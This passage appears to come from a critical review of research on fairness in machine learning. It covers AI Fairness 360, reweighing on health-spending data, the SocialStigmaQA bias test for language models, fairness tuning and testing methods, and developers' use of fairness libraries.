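All four of these comparisons use Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, so their results confirm one another less than results from separate datasets would. Adult dates from 1994, and its favorable label is a high income, which a bank, court or employer does not grant on the basis of a prediction. A smaller gap between groups on Adult shows that a method changes predictions as intended, but not that it spared anyone a wrongful refusal. None of the four comparisons followed people affected by a model in use.

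Chakraborty and colleagues thought that the bias in their datasets came mainly from unfair labels that people or algorithms had assigned in the past. Their method, Fairway, therefore trains one model on each group, such as men and women, and deletes the training records on which the two models disagree. On the Adult dataset, this removed 6,178 records, or 12.6 percent. But the procedure compares only the two predictions and doesn't use the record's own label, so a disagreement cannot show that the label is wrong.

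Checking a label requires another measure of what it is supposed to represent. Hospitals and insurers often use predicted spending to choose which patients to offer extra help managing their care, but spending is a poor stand-in for need if some groups get less care when they are equally ill. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) uses a survey that represents the US population outside institutions and records both spending and health, so spending can be checked against health.

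Singh and his IBM colleague trained a logistic regression on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 and tested it on a new group surveyed in 2015 and 2016. The model used age, sex, race, diagnoses and people's ratings of their own health in the first year to predict who would be in the top tenth for spending in the second. They then repeated the procedure with reweighing:

| People predicted to be in the top tenth | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
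|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Average number of chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Average hospital nights in the second year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

Before reweighing, the model was less likely to select Black people than white people, and the Black people it selected were sicker. Disparate impact was 6.8/10.7, or about 0.64. After reweighing, it was 1.11, and balanced accuracy had fallen from just under 73 percent to just over 71 percent.

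The health figures are better evidence than the improved ratio. Reweighing is designed to equalize rates, so a more equal rate mostly shows that the method worked as intended. The method does not refer to illness, yet the gap in chronic conditions closed and slightly reversed. But the gap in hospital nights narrowed only a little, and the Black people selected still spent about 65 percent more nights in hospital than the white people selected.

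Singh and Ramamurthy call the work preliminary. They tested one kind of model on one new group of people and did not repeat the test with different splits of the data to show how much the figures vary. They say that predicting health needs directly would be better, but that reweighing is useful because many organizations still focus on cost. The study used only past records, so it cannot show whether a fairer selection would have improved anyone's health.

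### Models that write text

The methods described so far assume a table with a column for the protected attribute and a prediction that is either favorable or unfavorable. A language model takes in and produces text, so it may have neither such a column nor such a prediction. Bellamy and colleagues noted that developers could extend the toolkit to unstructured data, but its original metrics and methods work on tables.

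Singh later helped build a test for such models, *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from a list of 93 characteristics that carry a stigma in the United States, such as facial scars, depression, living in a trailer park and having no children by choice. They wrote 37 short situations, each ending in a question, such as whether to hire a job candidate or renew a tenant's lease. They combined every situation with every stigma in three wordings and added 37 versions with no stigma, for a total of 10,360 prompts. The model had to answer yes, no or can't tell, and an answer counted as biased if it went against the person with the stigma.

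Two open models of the time, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, gave biased answers to between 45 and 59 percent of the prompts. Those totals are hard to interpret alone, because a model may tend to answer yes or no whether or not a prompt mentions a stigma. The versions without a stigma help to separate bias from that tendency. When "no" was the biased answer and Flan-T5 gave its most likely reply to the standard wording, it answered no 84 percent of the time with a stigma and 22 percent without one. That difference is large, though it rests on few questions. When "yes" was the biased answer and the researchers asked the model to think step by step, it answered yes 49 percent of the time with a stigma and 36 percent without one, so much of the apparent bias there was a general tendency to answer yes.

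The results also depended on chance and phrasing. Changing only the random seed, which affects the words a model picks, could shift the bias score by more than 10 percentage points. Describing a candidate as a perfect fit, or adding similar encouragement in other situations, cut the 84 percent figure to 47 percent. A developer who ran each question only once and in one wording could therefore get a misleading score.

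Stigmas about sex and drugs, such as HIV and cocaine use, drew the most biased answers, while those that named race or gender tended to draw fewer. A check limited to the usual protected attributes would have missed the worst results. Whether some of the answers show bias is debatable, because the list includes sex offenders, and a parent who keeps a child away from a sex offender's house is not obviously prejudiced. Nagireddy and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of stigma and question are problematic, and that the test is only in English and covers only American stigmas.

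Counting answers also misses bias in the explanations. One model, when asked whether to work with an Asian American real estate agent, answered yes but added that a white person would probably want a white agent. That reply counts as unbiased in the score. A developer could tabulate thousands of such answers and compute disparate impact for each stigma, but the table would not include the remark about white agents.

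Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 are now old and small, so their percentages do not describe current models, but the problem has not disappeared. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatizing language in clinical documentation skews the decisions of large language models. Two patients of the same race, sex and age could get different recommendations because a doctor wrote more harshly about one of them, and a metric that compares races, sexes or age groups would not reveal the difference. Researchers have also begun to test longer exchanges. *SDARE-Bench* (2026) examines how language models detect and respond to stigma in conversations between two people and in groups, where it is even harder to assign a single favorable or unfavorable label.

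## How software engineers responded and what developers do

The readers of *IEEE Software* build and maintain software for a living, so the article could change practice only if people like them began testing their models for bias. Many software engineering researchers have since taken up the subject, but those whose work is closest to the article's theme mostly cite the toolkit rather than the article.

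In *Software Fairness* (2022), Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues reviewed 164 papers. Their table of where fairness research has appeared lists the article among seven journal papers from software engineering, programming languages and security. They also cite a 2019 journal version of the toolkit paper as an example of a fully automatic tool.

Menzies edited the column and later coauthored *Fairway* and *Fair Enough*, but neither paper cites the article. *Fairway* cites the toolkit paper, and *Fair Enough* has four entries for the toolkit in its reference list. This is understandable, because researchers who run IBM's reweighing code have to credit it, but they can cite ProPublica directly for the claim that models can be biased.

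The article, published in 2019, also came too late to have started the field's growth. Of the 164 papers, 152 appeared in 2017 or later, and Soremekun and colleagues date the surge from a 2017 paper by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou on testing software for discrimination.

### Wording shared with a North Carolina State preprint

*Software Engineering for Fairness* (Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues, 2019), a short preprint from Menzies's group, has passages that nearly match the article's. It gives five of the article's six cases, omitting predictive policing, and cites the same news reports for them. Both texts call machine learning "always a form of statistical discrimination" and explain in almost the same words when discrimination becomes objectionable. Both say recidivism models were "more likely" to mislabel Black defendants "at almost twice the rate" of white defendants, an awkward combination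 that two teams would be unlikely to write independently. Their summaries of earlier research on fairness testing also overlap. The preprint does not cite the article in any of these passages.

The article and the preprint differ slightly. Bellamy and colleagues object to discrimination that disadvantages "certain groups or individuals", while the preprint refers only to privileged and unprivileged groups, so its test does not cover people with a record of default. Both texts acknowledge that models sometimes make better decisions than people, but the article cites the pieces on company directors and mortgage underwriting in support, while the preprint cites two papers on fairness in software engineering.

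It is unclear which text came first. The North Carolina State group posted the preprint in May 2019, and Bellamy and colleagues published the article online in mid-June, but the available version of the preprint dates from October. Menzies edited one text and coauthored the other, so either could have borrowed wording from the other.

### The case for testing before every release

In the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues go further than the article in saying who should act, calling it the "ethical duty" of software engineers to try to reduce discrimination by software. They propose that every model be tested for fairness before use, and that developers then adjust any model found to be biased. Teams that release new versions often would need to test for bias and mitigate it "before any release".

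Colleagues still sometimes asked them whether engineers should or could solve this problem. They replied that developers ought to make software meet the ethical standards required of it, and that engineers already had suitable tools. They added that even developers who disagree that this is their duty will have to act when users find a problem, because fixing problems is the maintainer's job. Chakraborty and colleagues relied more heavily on that last argument a year later in *Fairway*. They wrote that whether software engineers should work on bias was "no longer up to us", and that testing and mitigation should be a "routine part" of development.

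The appeal to users works for some of the article's cases but not others. Jacky Alciné could see the label that Google Photos had put on his pictures. A woman refused a loan cannot tell from that one decision whether the model treats women worse than men, and the software's user is the bank, not her. In Broward County, a news organization needed thousands of court records to find the disparity. If the people harmed by a model usually cannot detect the bias, the maintainer may never receive a complaint, which is a better reason to test before release than the one the group gave.

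The preprint offers mixed evidence that engineers can solve the problem. The team adjusted hyperparameters, settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the minimum number of records in a branch of a decision tree. Their search method, FLASH, tests some settings, uses the results to predict how others would perform, and tests the most promising one next. They searched for settings that gave high recall, few false positives and low values on two fairness metrics.

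Tuning logistic regression on the Adult census data cut the equal opportunity difference between women and men from 0.49 to 0.05. But recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04, so the tuned model identified only 4 percent of the high earners. The team calls this loss of recall "minor". With decision trees, tuning changed nothing on Adult or COMPAS and helped slightly on German Credit. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the racial gap fell from 0.34 to 0.23 at the same recall, although the team reports no improvement there. The team concludes that fair software "might be possible" without giving up other goals, which is about as much as these figures support.

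Computing time is no obstacle, since training, tuning and testing together took about 16 seconds on the Adult dataset and less on the other two. Telling the software what to test is harder and easy to get wrong, as the group's own papers show. For COMPAS, the 2019 preprint lists women as the privileged sex and "did recidivate" as the favorable label, while *Fair Enough*, by Majumder and colleagues, lists men and "did not reoffend."

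A prediction of reoffending does not benefit a defendant, so "did recidivate" is the wrong choice of favorable label. With "did not reoffend" as the favorable label, the equal opportunity difference compares how often the model is right, between groups, about people who do not reoffend, but with "did recidivate" it makes that comparison for people who do. If fairness specialists can set up a famous dataset in opposite ways, a bank's developers will need someone to review their settings before they trust an automatic check.

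### Changing one attribute at a time

Many software engineers who write about fairness testing use the term to mean generating artificial inputs and looking for pairs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions, rather than computing a group metric. At the bank, a tester would take the record of a woman the model refuses, change "woman" to "man", and run the model again. If the model now approves the application, the tester has found a discriminatory input.

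Chakraborty and colleagues describe two programs that search for discriminatory inputs. Themis fills in the attributes with random values. Aequitas also starts at random, but whenever it finds a discriminatory input, it makes small changes to that input to find more. Neither program needs a record of who repaid their loans, so a bank with doubtful labels could still use them.

Dey, Lohia, Nagar and Saha, who co-wrote the article, also worked on this approach. In 2019, they and Aniya Aggarwal published a method that combines two techniques. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would lead a program to take each possible path, and local explanation approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single input. Together, they let a tester search systematically without seeing inside the model. The method is closer to ordinary software testing than the group metrics in AI Fairness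 360 are.

A model can pass such a test and still treat the groups very differently. If the bank deletes the sex column, changing "woman" to "man" has no effect on the model, so the tester will never find a discriminatory pair. Yet a large gap between the groups can remain, as Kamiran and Calders found with the Dutch census data. A developer therefore also needs to use a group metric and decide how large a gap to accept.

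### Requirements, combined groups and later versions

Researchers have written much more about running fairness checks than about deciding what the checks should require. In Soremekun and colleagues' survey, 20 papers deal with generating tests and 14 with mitigation, but only four with requirements, the work of deciding what software must do before developers build it. One of the four is *The Secret to Better AI and Better Software (Is Requirements Engineering)*, a 2021 piece in *IEEE Software* that Menzies coauthored. The survey also counts 18 fully automatic tools and only two that involve a person.

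Most of the methods in the survey also examine one attribute at a time. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The approval rate is 50 percent for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. Disparate impact is 1 for both sex and race, so the model passes both checks. But the bank approves 70 percent of white women and 30 percent of Black women, a ratio of about 0.43. *Gender Shades* had found its highest error rates in a combined group, darker-skinned women. A team can compute the metrics for combined groups, but these groups have fewer people, so the results are less certain.

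A check before release also covers only the decisions the model would make at that moment. Soremekun and colleagues describe fairness over a sequence of decisions as an open problem, because past decisions can affect later data. If the bank's first model refuses most women, the bank collects few repayment records from women, and the developers of the second model have less evidence that women repay. Testing each new version would help, but a test set drawn from the bank's own borrowers would also include few women.

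### Use in practice

Bellamy and colleagues wrote that developers too often ignored bias mitigation, but gave no count of projects. Das and colleagues (2025) later counted 204 public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share software, that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. They also analyzed 4,212 issue discussions, where developers report problems and propose changes. In these discussions, developers struggled to say what fairness meant in their own context.

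The discussions are more informative than the count because they show that people who were already interested still had trouble with the definition. Researchers have a related difficulty choosing fairness metrics. Majumder and colleagues began *Fair Enough* after reviewers challenged their choice of metrics in other work. They looked at 60 recent papers, only 13 of which used more than five fairness metrics, and found no principled argument in the literature for which ones a paper has to report.

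Large companies have built their own tools. Chakraborty and colleagues mention Fairness Flow, which Facebook said could determine whether an algorithm was biased. Majumder and colleagues add LiFT, which LinkedIn created to compute fairness metrics in large systems, and an internal Amazon study of 18 metrics. These projects show that the companies put engineers to work on the problem, but not how many models they tested or what happened to any that failed.

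In 2020 IBM gave up sole stewardship of its toolkit, AI Fairness 360, which moved to the AI body of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Bellamy and colleagues had ended the article by asking for contributions, and by then one outsider had already added a technique.

Developers may also test for bias because someone else demands it. Majumder and colleagues write that software "cannot be used" under guidelines from the European Union and the engineering association IEEE if it discriminates against a person because of sex, race or age. "Cannot" is too strong, because the documents they cite are ethical guidelines, not laws. They also report that Timnit Gebru, coauthor of *Gender Shades*, argued in 2021 for regulation requiring companies to show that their technologies are harmless before deploying them.

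Majumder and colleagues suggest that their shorter list of metrics would let a company make that case in a smaller, simpler report. But a company that chose its own metrics could pick ones that make nearly every model look fair. The researchers also warn that an algorithm might satisfy every metric in their study and still perpetuate inequity. Their example is a fair model with license fees so high that only a few organizations can afford to use it.
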